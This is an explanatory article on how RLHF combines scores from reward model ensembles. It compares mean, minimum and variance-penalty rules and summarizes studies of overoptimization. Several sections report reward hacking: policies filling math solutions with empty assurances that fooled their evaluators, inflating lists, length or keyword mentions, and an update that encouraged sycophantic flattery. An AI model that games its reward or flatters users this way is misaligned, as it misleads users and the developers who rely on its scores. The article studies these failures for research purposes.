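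Adding a signal with a small weight can reverse what training encourages. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 0.7 and subtracts one point for each unit of flattery, while the other signals together have a weight of 0.3 and add two points. The net effect is −0.7 + 0.6 = −0.1, so training slightly discourages flattery. If a new feedback signal with a weight of 0.1 also adds two points, and the old weights are cut by a tenth to make room, the net effect becomes −0.09 + 0.2 = +0.11. Training then encourages flattery, even though the primary signal still has by far the largest weight.

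OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the feedback reward from those of the other changes in the update. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Offline evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update.

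## Choosing a conservative rule: the minimum, the variance penalty and their cost

In a weighted sum, one very high score can outweigh several low ones. This is risky because training treats the two kinds of error differently. If a reward model underrates a good response, the policy misses an opportunity. If it overrates a bad response, training finds that response and makes it more common. Conservative rules therefore lower a response's score when the members disagree about it. The two usual ones, next to the plain mean, are:

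- mean: r̄ = (r₁ + … + r_J) / J
- minimum: the lowest of r₁, …, r_J
- variance rule: r̄ − λ · spread, where the spread is again the scores' mean squared distance from r̄, and λ sets the strength of the penalty

### One formula for all three

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single idea. They replace the score of a response with a probability distribution over what its reward might be. They then imagine an adversary who can shift this distribution towards low rewards, at a cost of β for each nat of KL divergence from the original. The adversary does best by multiplying the probability of each possible reward r by exp(−r/β). The expected reward after this shift, plus the adversary's cost, is

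r̃ = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

For an ensemble, E is the average over the members. A large β heavily penalizes shifting the distribution, so the formula approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears, all the probability moves to the lowest score, and the formula approaches the minimum. For values in between, the formula's series expansion begins with r̄ − spread/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). The remaining terms vanish if the distribution is normal.

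Each rule thus makes an assumption about the members' errors. The mean treats uncertainty about the reward as harmless. The minimum suits reward models that may be wrong by any amount. The variance rule suits errors that follow a bell curve, and it can go badly wrong when they don't. Suppose two members give a response scores of 0 and 4:

| β | Exact formula | Variance rule, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
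| 10 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | −2 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | −18 |

The exact formula always stays between the minimum, 0, and the mean, 2. The variance rule falls below both members' scores when β is less than 1, and Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' scores can justify such a value. They still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives little information about the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five members.

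The variance rule can also reverse a preference that all members share. At λ = 0.5, a response that two members score 1 and 7 gets 4 − 0.5 · 9 = −0.5, while a response that both score 0 gets 0. Training would therefore favour the second response even though both members prefer the first. The resulting policy can end up inside the members' frontier, unlike one that maximizes a positively weighted sum.

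The case for caution rests on the assumption that errors will work against the developer, which is plausible when a policy is searching for them. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify caution. Hahami and colleagues show that ordinary Bayesian averaging, with no adversary, leads to the same formula with the signs reversed, β · log E[exp(r/β)], so uncertainty raises the score. The resulting policy multiplies each response's starting probability by the average of exp(r_i/β) over the members. In the earlier example of two members that prefer 400 and 100 words, this policy would write some answers near each length instead of settling on 250, unless β were very large.

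### The price of caution when biases oppose

Caution has a cost that the mean avoids when two members have exactly opposite biases. Take the mirror-image pair again, measuring length f in hundreds of words above the typical answer to the prompt:

r_A = q + a·f and r_B = q − a·f

The ensemble's mean score is q, and its minimum is q − a·|f|. The variance is a²f², so the variance penalty gives a score of q − λa²f². Both conservative rules lower the score of every answer except those of typical length (f = 0), where the members agree. They therefore pull the policy towards typical length, whatever length is best.

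Suppose a prompt calls for an answer 300 words longer than usual, so that q = −(f − 3)², and let a = 2 and λ = 0.5:

| Reward | Formula | Best f | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | −(f − 3)² + 2f | 4 | 1 |
| B alone | −(f − 3)² − 2f | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | −(f − 3)² | 3 | 0 |
| Minimum | −(f − 3)² − 2·\|f\| | 2 | 1 |
| Variance rule | −(f − 3)² − 2f² | 1 | 4 |

The minimum does no better than B alone. B gives the lower score to every answer longer than typical, so the minimum is just B's score, with B's whole bias. On prompts that call for unusually short answers, the minimum is A's score, with A's bias. The developer chose A and B because their biases cancel, but taking the minimum prevents this on every prompt.

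The variance rule does worse, because its answer is shorter than either member would produce alone, and both members score f = 2 higher than f = 1. The normal approximation causes this, since the exact formula with the matching β of 1 has its optimum at almost exactly 2.

The two rules distort the answers to other prompts differently. If the right value is F, the minimum moves the answer towards zero by a/2, which is 1 here, and stops at zero, so all prompts with F between −1 and 1 get answers of the same length. The variance rule divides F by 1 + λa², which is 3 here. When F = 9, the minimum gives 8 and the variance rule gives 3. When F = 0.5, they give 0 and 0.17. The minimum therefore distorts the answer less for prompts with unusual needs, and the variance rule distorts it less for nearly typical ones.

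Stronger opposing biases make the problem worse. With a = 6, the mean still picks 3, but the minimum picks 0 and the variance rule picks 0.16. So a pair of members with exactly opposite errors is the best possible choice for averaging but a poor choice for a conservative rule.

### Where the members agree depends on their zero points

The pull towards f = 0 relied on the two members having the same zero point, which comparison data doesn't guarantee. A mismatch affects the conservative rules but not a policy trained on the mean.

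If B's scores in the example were all 20 points higher, A's and B's scores would be equal at f = 5 instead of f = 0. The mean would still pick 3, but the minimum would now pick 4 and the variance rule 4.3, so both of these rules would make answers too long instead of too short. With a large enough offset, A would have the lower score on every plausible answer, and taking the minimum would be the same as using A alone.

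Before applying a conservative rule, a developer has to put the reward models' scores on a common baseline for each prompt, for example by subtracting each model's average score for the prompt or its score for a reference response. The choice of baseline determines which responses count as agreed upon, and so which responses the rule steers the policy toward.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents PEPO, a method that splits the preference data into separate parts and trains one policy on each with a cautious variant of direct preference optimization, without explicit reward models. Each policy implies a reward for a response, which depends on how much training raised that response's probability. To align these rewards, PEPO subtracts each policy's average implied reward on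 the other parts' responses to the same prompt, then takes the minimum across policies. Apart from this correction, a response's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability any policy gives it.

In the earlier example of two values, one policy answers "freedom" 80% of the time and "love" 20%, and the other answers "freedom" 10% of the time and "love" 90%. If the corrections are equal, the minimum probabilities are 0.1 for "freedom" and 0.2 for "love", so the combination answers "love" two times out of three. The minimum therefore also produces a compromise between the two policies, with slightly more "love" than the 60% that came from averaging the reward scores.

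To draw a response, PEPO samples from one policy and accepts the result with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's own probability. In this example it would accept 30% of the samples. It discards more samples when the policies overlap less, so disagreement also increases computing time. In Barla and colleagues' theory, the best ensemble size is the smallest one that guarantees sufficient caution, because each additional member leaves less data for the others. In their experiments, PEPO improved on ordinary direct preference optimization for models of 7 to 34 billion parameters.

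### When one member is badly wrong

Caution pays off when the disagreement comes from one member's blunder. Suppose a user asks about a court case that doesn't exist, and three aligned reward models score two answers:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance rule, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that it can't find the case | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Invents a detailed ruling | 1, 1, 10 | 4 | 1 | −5 |

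The invention has the higher mean because a single member overrates it by a wide margin, but both conservative rules rank the honest answer higher. Adding members reduces the error in the mean only slowly, since with J members the faulty one still contributes 1/J of its error, and a policy may find responses on which that error is enormous. The minimum works however large the error is, as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response.

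The same condition holds in the mirror-image example, where one of the two members always underrates the answer. The minimum there is never higher than true quality, as intended. But it falls short by a different amount for each answer, so the answer with the highest minimum isn't the best one.

Taking the minimum also lets any single member veto an answer. If a good answer scores 5, 5 and −4, and a mediocre one scores 1 with all three members, the good answer ranks higher under the mean (2 against 1) but lower under the minimum (−4 against 1). A single member that wrongly penalizes medical terms could then keep a policy from using them at all.

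Random noise also affects the minimum more than the mean. With five independent, normally distributed errors of variance σ², the error variance is 0.2σ² for the mean and about 0.45σ² for the minimum, because the minimum uses only one of the five scores. Hahami and colleagues say this loss of information is why Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum could do worse than the mean with small or highly correlated ensembles. Afrin and Shihab's test was too small to distinguish between the rules.

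### The experiment behind the conservative rules

The main early evidence for conservative rules comes from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Coste and colleagues followed the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and a policy with 1.4 billion. The gold model labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Because human annotators often disagree, the team also flipped 25% of the labels at random in one version of the data.

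They trained five reward models on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. The seed determined the initial values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. They then optimized the policy with best-of-n, using up to 12,500 responses per prompt, and with 3,000 steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

With best-of-n, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all raised the final gold reward above the average result for a single member, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with some labels flipped. Using the mean still led to overoptimization when labels were flipped, while the other two rules prevented it. With PPO, a KL penalty of 0.01 was enough to stop overoptimization under either conservative rule, without notably lowering gold reward. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which restricted the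 policy so much that its final reward was clearly lower.

Percentage gains in reward are hard to interpret because they depend on where the gold model's zero lies. Win rates are clearer, so the table shows how often the gold model scored the ensemble's answer higher than a single reward model's answer when all the reward models were trained on noisy labels.

| Size of each reward model | Optimization | Mean | Variance rule, λ = 0.5 |
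|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

With best-of-n, most of the benefit came from using an ensemble, and the choice of rule added between 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points. With PPO, the variance rule added 7 to 8 points, though the results varied by about 3 points depending on which single model served as the opponent. Conservative rules seem to matter more when training changes the policy than when best-of-n only selects from its samples.

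The members' disagreement during PPO supports this reading. When the policy was optimized against the members' mean score and the labels were noisy, the variance of their scores rose about 2.5-fold during training, a sign that the policy was finding responses that only some members overrated. With the variance penalty, it rose by about 20%. The exact strength of the penalty made little difference, and the gains levelled off at four or five members.

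This design tests random error far more than opposing bias. The five members started from the same language model and learned from the same comparisons, including the same flipped labels, so if one learned from the data to prefer long answers, the others did too. They differed mostly because of randomness in training, which affects their scores most on unfamiliar responses. Disagreement on those responses is a good warning sign, because a policy that produces them has probably learned to do so because at least one member overestimated their reward.

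Members can also disagree because they have opposing biases. One that favours long answers and one that favours short ones will disagree about ordinary responses, and their average may be right. A conservative rule can't distinguish this disagreement from one caused by a blunder using only a single response's scores. A developer who has measured the biases could get some of the benefits of both averaging and the minimum by first averaging members with opposite biases, then taking the minimum over several such averages.

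Conservative rules also leave the members' shared errors in place, as in an example from Coste and colleagues. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model repeated the same phrases about a major hub in a long paragraph. The policies trained with conservative rules wrote more sensible text about the right airport but overstated its distance from the city, which is about 14 miles. The policy trained with the minimum gave 43 miles, and the one trained with the variance penalty gave about 70. Presumably none of the five small reward models could detect these errors, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

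### Staying uncertain instead of splitting the difference

All these rules turn conflicting scores into one number and act on it. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that an agent should instead consider a range of possible rewards, avoid steps it can't undo, and find out more. They discuss conflicts between two reward functions inferred from different evidence about the same person. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast because it is healthy, but she nearly always chooses cake. At least one of the two inferences must be wrong, and it isn't clear which.

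One of their examples is an assistant that books a flight for Alice. She has said that she wants the shortest flight, which gives a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings suggest that she prefers cheap flights, which gives −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Four flights are available:

| Flight | Reward from her words | Reward from her bookings | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
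| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 | −82 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 | −47 |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 | −56 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 | −82 |

The mean and the minimum both select the $2 flight. The variance rule also selects it at any strength, because the two rewards disagree least about that flight. Being conservative therefore makes no difference here. Yet any of the four flights could be the right choice, depending on how much an hour of Alice's time is worth to her. The cheapest flight is best below $0.25, the $2 flight between $0.25 and $1.33, the $6 flight between $1.33 and $3, and the shortest flight above $3.

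Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that the assistant should ask her. If both rewards are equally likely and her answer would reveal the right one, the assistant could then book a flight worth −18 in either case, whereas the $2 flight averages −35. Asking is therefore worth 17 points, minus whatever trouble it causes her. Scoring flights with any of the three rules misses this value because it comes from information the assistant doesn't have yet.

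They list four requirements for a good range of possible rewards:

- It should allow for errors in individual features. For each feature, the weight from either source might be the correct one, in any combination.
- It should include the trade-offs that lie between the two sources, such as all the values of an hour between those implied by Alice's words and by her bookings.
- It should be informative. If both sources lead to the same behaviour, such as using soap to wash dishes, the agent shouldn't have to ask about it.
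- It should be balanced, so that the behaviour favoured by each source is about equally likely.

Adding the two rewards produces a single reward function rather than a range. The sum meets only a weaker form of the third requirement, which applies when both sources lead to identical behaviour in every respect.

The requirements can conflict. In a small simulated kitchen, an agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. It can't reverse any of these steps. One reward gives 3 points for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. If either source might be wrong about any single food, perhaps only pasta has value, and the agent should leave the flour alone. If the agent trusts what the two sources have in common, it should make dough, because neither source on its own would lead to pasta. No method satisfied both demands.

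Their preferred method, MIRD, simulates agents that pursue each reward and mixes their behaviour in random proportions, rather than averaging the rewards' weights. It then infers a reward function that would explain each mixture. They prove that following any reward inferred this way is never worse than following the worse of the two original rewards. MIRD meets the third and fourth requirements but not the first two. A variant meets the first, second and fourth, and a weak form of the third.

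These tests used a toy world with a few features, and the researchers note that the method could require too many resources in realistic settings. The idea still applies to the answer-length example, where a policy might ask whether the user wants a summary or a full account instead of settling on 250 words. Training would encourage this only if the reward covered the whole conversation, including how the assistant uses the user's reply.

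### Worst cases without an ensemble

Taking the minimum protects only against errors that the members disagree about. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider a much larger set of possible errors and need only one reward model. They assume that its scores have a correlation of η with true reward on the starting policy's responses. Any function with that correlation could be the true reward, so they train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

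This worst case has an exact formula. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting policy. Let m be the new policy's average score from the reward model, and let D be its chi-squared divergence from the starting policy, a measure of distance that weighs large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. The guaranteed improvement in true reward is

η·m − √(1 − η²) · √(D − m²)

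D − m² measures the part of the policy's change that doesn't show up as a higher score. The formula assumes that this part does as much harm as the correlation allows. At η = 0.4, the guarantee is positive only if m is at least 2.3 times √(D − m²), so the policy's change must go mostly into raising the score. Assuming the worst case over all possible errors therefore produces a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, similar in purpose to the KL penalty.

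Liu and colleagues compared their method with an ensemble on a chat task. The proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for true reward. The ensemble had five 70-million-parameter members that differed only in their seed. Liu and colleagues also tested ORPO, an earlier method that penalizes distance from the starting policy more directly.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
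|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −0.29 | 15.97 |
| Trained on the ensemble | −0.17 | 16.12 |
| Worst-case method | −0.21 | 16.32 |
| ORPO | −0.23 | 16.51 |

Among the three trained policies, the one with the highest proxy reward had the lowest true reward. Liu and colleagues conclude that ensembles alone are not enough to prevent reward hacking. That is fair for this ensemble, but it averaged its members' scores, so the comparison doesn't test the minimum or the variance penalty. Its members also had few sources of disagreement. A developer could combine the two approaches by using an ensemble to supply the proxy for the worst-case method, as the researchers suggest.

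The worst-case method also scored lower than ORPO here. This may be partly because ORPO's setting came from a search that used the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. For the worst-case method, η was chosen by the method's own worst-case score, and on that measure it beat both alternatives.

Another of their tests shows how much the wrong degree of caution can reduce the true reward. In a small grid world, an agent should water tomatoes, but the proxy gives a large bonus for standing at a sprinkler. The starting policy earned a true reward of 5.96, and training with η = 0.4 raised this to 8.24. The true reward fell to 0.13 when training was too cautious (η = 0.1, which treats the proxy as nearly worthless) and to 0.37 when it was not cautious enough (η = 0.9, which treats the proxy as nearly perfect).

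### A claim that caution backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, go further and claim that cautious training makes later reward hacking worse. They trained three versions of the language model Qwen3-14B on fixed preference data with direct preference optimization, each with a different penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They then trained each version on mathematics problems, using the average score of three reward models as the reward. To measure hacking, they summed the amounts by which the relative gain in the reward models' score exceeded the relative gain in correct answers. The total was 31.1 for the weakest penalty, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the strongest.

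This experiment applied caution through a penalty on distance during the first stage of training. The ensemble in the second stage used the mean, so the result is not evidence against the minimum or the variance rule. It is also weak evidence for the claim itself, because three values fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The strength of the first-stage penalty also helped set the second-stage penalty, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

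The measure of damage is doubtful too. It counts only moments when the proxy's gain exceeded the real gain, but the difference was negative for most of training. With the weakest penalty, the difference fell to about −3 million, which suggests the calculation divided by a starting value close to zero.

The measurements also don't fit the proposed explanation that a strong penalty makes a policy's outputs less varied and therefore easier to exploit. The three policies had almost the same entropy, a measure of variety, before the second stage (0.81 to 0.82), and the most cautious one gained a little entropy during it. The paper's proposition states that entropy falls as the penalty gets stronger, but the proof in the appendix shows that entropy rises. The reward models did disagree slightly more about the most cautious policy's answers, with an average standard deviation of 2.09 compared with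 1.80 for the least cautious. A variance penalty in the second stage would have acted on this disagreement, but Sahoo and colleagues didn't try one.

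## Training against an ensemble: what improved and what every member got wrong

The five reward models of Coste and colleagues all started from the same language model and were trained on the same labels, which another reward model had produced. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences and ensemble members that had less in common. Its ensembles also delayed overoptimization, but the policies still learned undesirable behaviors that averaging did not stop. Later studies varied the members in other ways, so we can see which differences between members matter.

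### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five versions differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each version five times with new seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

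They built two kinds of five-member ensemble from these. The members of a fine-tune ensemble all come from the same pretrained model, while those of a pretrain ensemble each come from a different one. The comparison tests Gleave and Irving's suspicion that their ensemble members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model.

The three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR), writing an assistant's next reply in a conversation (Helpfulness), and writing news summaries that the article supports (XSum/NLI). The reward models learned from human comparisons for the first two tasks and, for XSum/NLI, from examples labelled by whether one text follows from another.

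Two models evaluated the results. One was T5-XXL, a larger T5 reward model fine-tuned on the same data as the ensemble members. The other was PaLM 2 Large, a general language model that had not been trained on those data and picked the better of two responses.

The 25 reward models for a task had similar accuracy on unseen comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter models averaged 71.4% on TL;DR, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores diverged when they had to choose among many candidates. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 to 2.88. The chosen summaries averaged 2.63 when scored by models with the same pretraining, which makes the gain 11% smaller, and 2.35 when scored by models with different pretraining, which makes it 24% smaller. A fine-tune ensemble, whose members share the same pretraining, therefore misses more than half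 of the exaggeration that a pretrain ensemble, whose members were pretrained separately, can reveal.

### What the ensembles improved

The table below shows best-of-n results, with 64 candidates for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness. Each figure is the share of prompts where T5-XXL scored the selected response above an ordinary sample from the starting policy. Both ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

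| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

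On TL;DR, the pretrain ensembles improved on a single model by more than twice as much as the fine-tune ensembles did. An ensemble of five independently pretrained models, each with 770 million parameters, did about as well as one model with 3 billion. Single reward models also came last on both tasks in PaLM 2's rankings. In those rankings, pretrain ensembles again beat fine-tune ensembles on TL;DR, but the two did not differ significantly on Helpfulness.

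The choice of aggregation rule mattered less than the choice of ensemble members. For the largest pretrain ensemble on TL;DR, the win rate was 90.0% with the mean, 89.5% with the mean minus one standard deviation, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the minimum. Conservative rules did slightly better only with smaller reward models on TL;DR, where random error is probably larger.

For reinforcement learning, the team trained a separate policy for each strength of the KL penalty, β, and let each run continue roughly to convergence. These are the T5-XXL rewards on Helpfulness, again with the mean:

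| β | Single, 220M | Fine-tune, 220M | Pretrain, 220M | Single, 3B | Fine-tune, 3B | Pretrain, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.02 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |
| 0.01 | not run | not run | not run | 2.25 | 2.56 | 2.65 |

Optimization gets stronger going down the table. With small reward models, all three columns eventually fall, but the pretrain ensemble peaks later and higher than the single model. The simple model of separate biases predicts this pattern. With large reward models, only the single model has started to decline by the last row.

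A conservative rule didn't reliably help here either. For the small models at β = 0.025, subtracting the standard deviation raised the fine-tune ensemble's result from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretrain ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64.

The results for large models are probably too favorable. Win rates fell at high KL divergence in more cases when PaLM 2 was the evaluator than when T5-XXL was. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that an evaluator fine-tuned on the same preference data as the ensemble members can overestimate performance. T5-XXL may have learned the same errors from those data as the members did.

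This also helps explain why they were less optimistic than Coste and colleagues. In an experiment where a gold reward model provides the labels, its scores define quality, so if it favors long answers, a policy that produces them is not making an error. With human preference data, every ensemble member can learn a bias that an outside judge can notice.

### Habits that survived averaging

Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against pretrain ensembles, the more diverse kind, made up of 770-million-parameter models. They compared the policies' outputs with the preference data and found five large shifts.

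After training against the ensemble on Helpfulness, the policy began to answer in lists roughly 50% of the time. About 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, and the share was the same among preferred and rejected responses. Three of the five members, each used alone, produced policies with a similar share of lists to the ensemble's. So an ensemble can pass on a bias even when some members have it only weakly.

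On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text copied from the post. The preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than the rejected ones and copied slightly more, but the trained policy's changes were far larger. On XSum/NLI, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. This happened with every member and with the ensemble, and ensembles of either kind only slightly improved results on this task.

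The short news summaries differ from the other cases because the reward models may have been right. Suppose each claim in a summary has a 5% chance of lacking support in the article, independently of the others. A summary with one claim is then fully supported 95% of the time, and a summary with five claims 77% of the time, so saying less is safer. But the reward doesn't account for readers wanting information, and adding more factuality models to the ensemble wouldn't fix that.

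Summaries grew under one objective and shrank under the other, so adding the two rewards looks like a natural fix. Nobody in this study tried it, but part of the result is predictable. The quality reward gives credit for content, which should discourage nearly empty summaries, and the factuality reward penalizes invented content, which should discourage padding with false details.

The sum still wouldn't identify the right length, because the length it favored would depend on the weights and on how steeply each reward falls away from its preferred length, and neither is related to how much a reader wants to know about a particular article. Copying could even get worse. The quality reward already scores it too highly, and the factuality reward wouldn't lower that score, because a sentence taken word for word from the article is supported by it.

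### Why members extrapolate alike

Even independently pretrained reward models can agree about responses unlike any they have seen. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier work on ensembles, which found that members' disagreement is a good measure of uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad examples but is too small far from the training data. Training against the ensemble moves the policy toward responses that are far from that data.

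A small example shows how disagreement can grow and still give no useful warning. Let f be the length of a summary, in standard deviations from the typical length in the preference data. Suppose nearly all the data lie between f = −2 and f = 2, and longer summaries are slightly better in this range. Five ensemble members each fit a straight line to the data, with slopes that average 0.3 and have a standard deviation of 0.05.

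| Length, f | Mean score | Standard deviation across members |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.5 |

The members' scores differ ten times as much at f = 10 as at f = 1, but their average is also ten times as high, and all five still score the longer summary above the typical one. Taking the minimum doesn't help, because the lowest of five such slopes is typically about 0.24, which is still positive. The variance rule with λ = 0.5 gives a score of 0.3f − 0.00125f², which keeps rising until f = 120. If readers lose patience at f = 2, every rule pushes the policy far past that point.

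Real reward models are more complicated than straight lines, and the study didn't test this explanation directly. But all five members learned from the same comparisons, which contain no examples of a summary that is far too long. Pretraining a member with a new seed changes how it represents text but doesn't supply the missing examples.

Eisenstein and colleagues expect the same weakness in other uncertainty measures that don't account for distance from the training data. They suggest methods that represent this distance explicitly. A KL penalty is only a partial substitute because it measures distance from the starting policy, whose responses may already differ from those in the preference data.

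### Four evaluators from four developers

Different seeds are a modest source of diversity. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, combined language models from four developers instead. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K's school math problems without the correct answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator, given the problem and solution, would say "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct.

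At first, with the policy acting as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, close to the result of training with the real answers. But as training continued, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with empty assurances that the answer followed logically, or repeated the answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts compare the evaluator's weakness to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to say yes.

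They then used four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward was the average of their log-probabilities. It rose more smoothly than before, but training ended in the same collapse, with the policy producing wrong solutions that most of the evaluators scored highly.

Averaging logarithms is fairly cautious, which makes the result more striking. If three evaluators put the chance of "Yes" at 99% and one puts it at 1%, averaging the logarithms gives a probability of 31%, whereas the ordinary mean is 75%. A low score from a single evaluator could therefore have greatly reduced the policy's reward. The collapse suggests that nearly all of the evaluators gave high scores to confident but empty reasoning.

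The test was harsh because one of the four evaluators was the policy itself, which changed during training, and because the training loss had no KL penalty. The experiment shows that using evaluators from different developers isn't enough on its own, but it doesn't show how long they would remain effective with a KL penalty.

A little outside information helped much more. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer on 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. The logarithm in the reward may explain why so few answers were enough. Raising the chance of "Yes" from 95% to 99% adds only 0.04 to the reward, but an evaluator that has been shown the correct answer might give a wrong one a 0.01% chance, for a reward of −9.2, which outweighs more than 200 of those gains.

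### Averaging the weights

Running several reward models on every response takes a lot of compute. Weight-averaged reward models (WARM) avoid this by averaging the parameters of several networks into one. The networks have to start from the same pretrained model, like the policies in Rame and colleagues' soups, so the method gives up the diversity in pretraining that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

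In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested WARM on preference data with a known bias. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that kept mentioning AI or a bad answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a training pair. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%. With human raters, the figures were 36% and 1.3%.

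The raters chose answers for their quality, but the comparisons don't record their reasons. To see what the reward models had learned, Hahm and colleagues wrote 1,000 pairs of answers with similar content. In each pair, one answer mentioned AI frequently. An ordinary reward model trained on the biased preferences scored that answer higher in 76.9% of pairs, and WARM did so in 96.8%.

The scores suggest that averaging made the preference more consistent by removing random error that had sometimes masked the bias. The version with AI led by an average of 0.61 points under the ordinary model and 0.64 under WARM, so the bias was about the same size. But the standard deviation of all the scores was 1.68 under the ordinary model and only 0.97 under WARM. If the lead in each pair is normally distributed, the preference's rise from 76.9% to 96.8% means that the standard deviation of the lead fell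 by more than half. This explanation is an inference from summary figures, since the study compared WARM with one ordinary model and not with WARM's own members.

During reinforcement learning with WARM, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose to 100%, as it did with the ordinary reward model. More than 90% of the answers from the policy trained with WARM also beat those of the starting policy, so a developer who tracked only win rates would have thought the training had succeeded.

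Using reward models without the bias solves only part of the problem. Hahm and colleagues tested four published reward models that scored the version without AI higher in 70% to 87% of the matched pairs. Best-of-n with each of them still selected more answers that mentioned AI as n grew. The good answers among the samples were the ones with the keyword, so a reward model that ranked them correctly also selected the keyword. An ensemble of these four would presumably do the same, because the unwanted feature comes from the policy's samples.

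### Two policies that vote on the answer

Ensembles have had clearer success in training on mathematics problems without an answer key. A common method treats the policy's most frequent answer as correct and rewards attempts that reach it. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* that if the policy is confidently wrong, this reward makes it more confident and the mistake harder to correct.

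Their remedy pools the attempts of two policies, each trained on a different part of the questions. Suppose the right answer is 15. The first policy answers 12 in five of eight attempts and 15 in three, while the second answers 12 once and 15 seven times. A vote among the first policy's attempts alone would reward the wrong answer, but the pooled vote favours 15 by ten to six.

The method also allows for doubt. The reward for an attempt is

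(1 − α) · (share of all attempts with this answer) + α · (1 if it is the majority answer, otherwise 0)

where α is higher when the policies are more confident in the majority answer. With α = 0.6, an attempt that reaches 15 earns 0.85 and one that reaches 12 earns 0.15. When confidence is low, the method also trains on fewer of the majority's attempts. At the end, it merges the two policies into one.

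The table gives averages over six mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The last column is the share of problems that the policy solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The policy's own majority answer | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Best earlier method without labels | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Two policies with the additions above | 37.5% | 52.8% |
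| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

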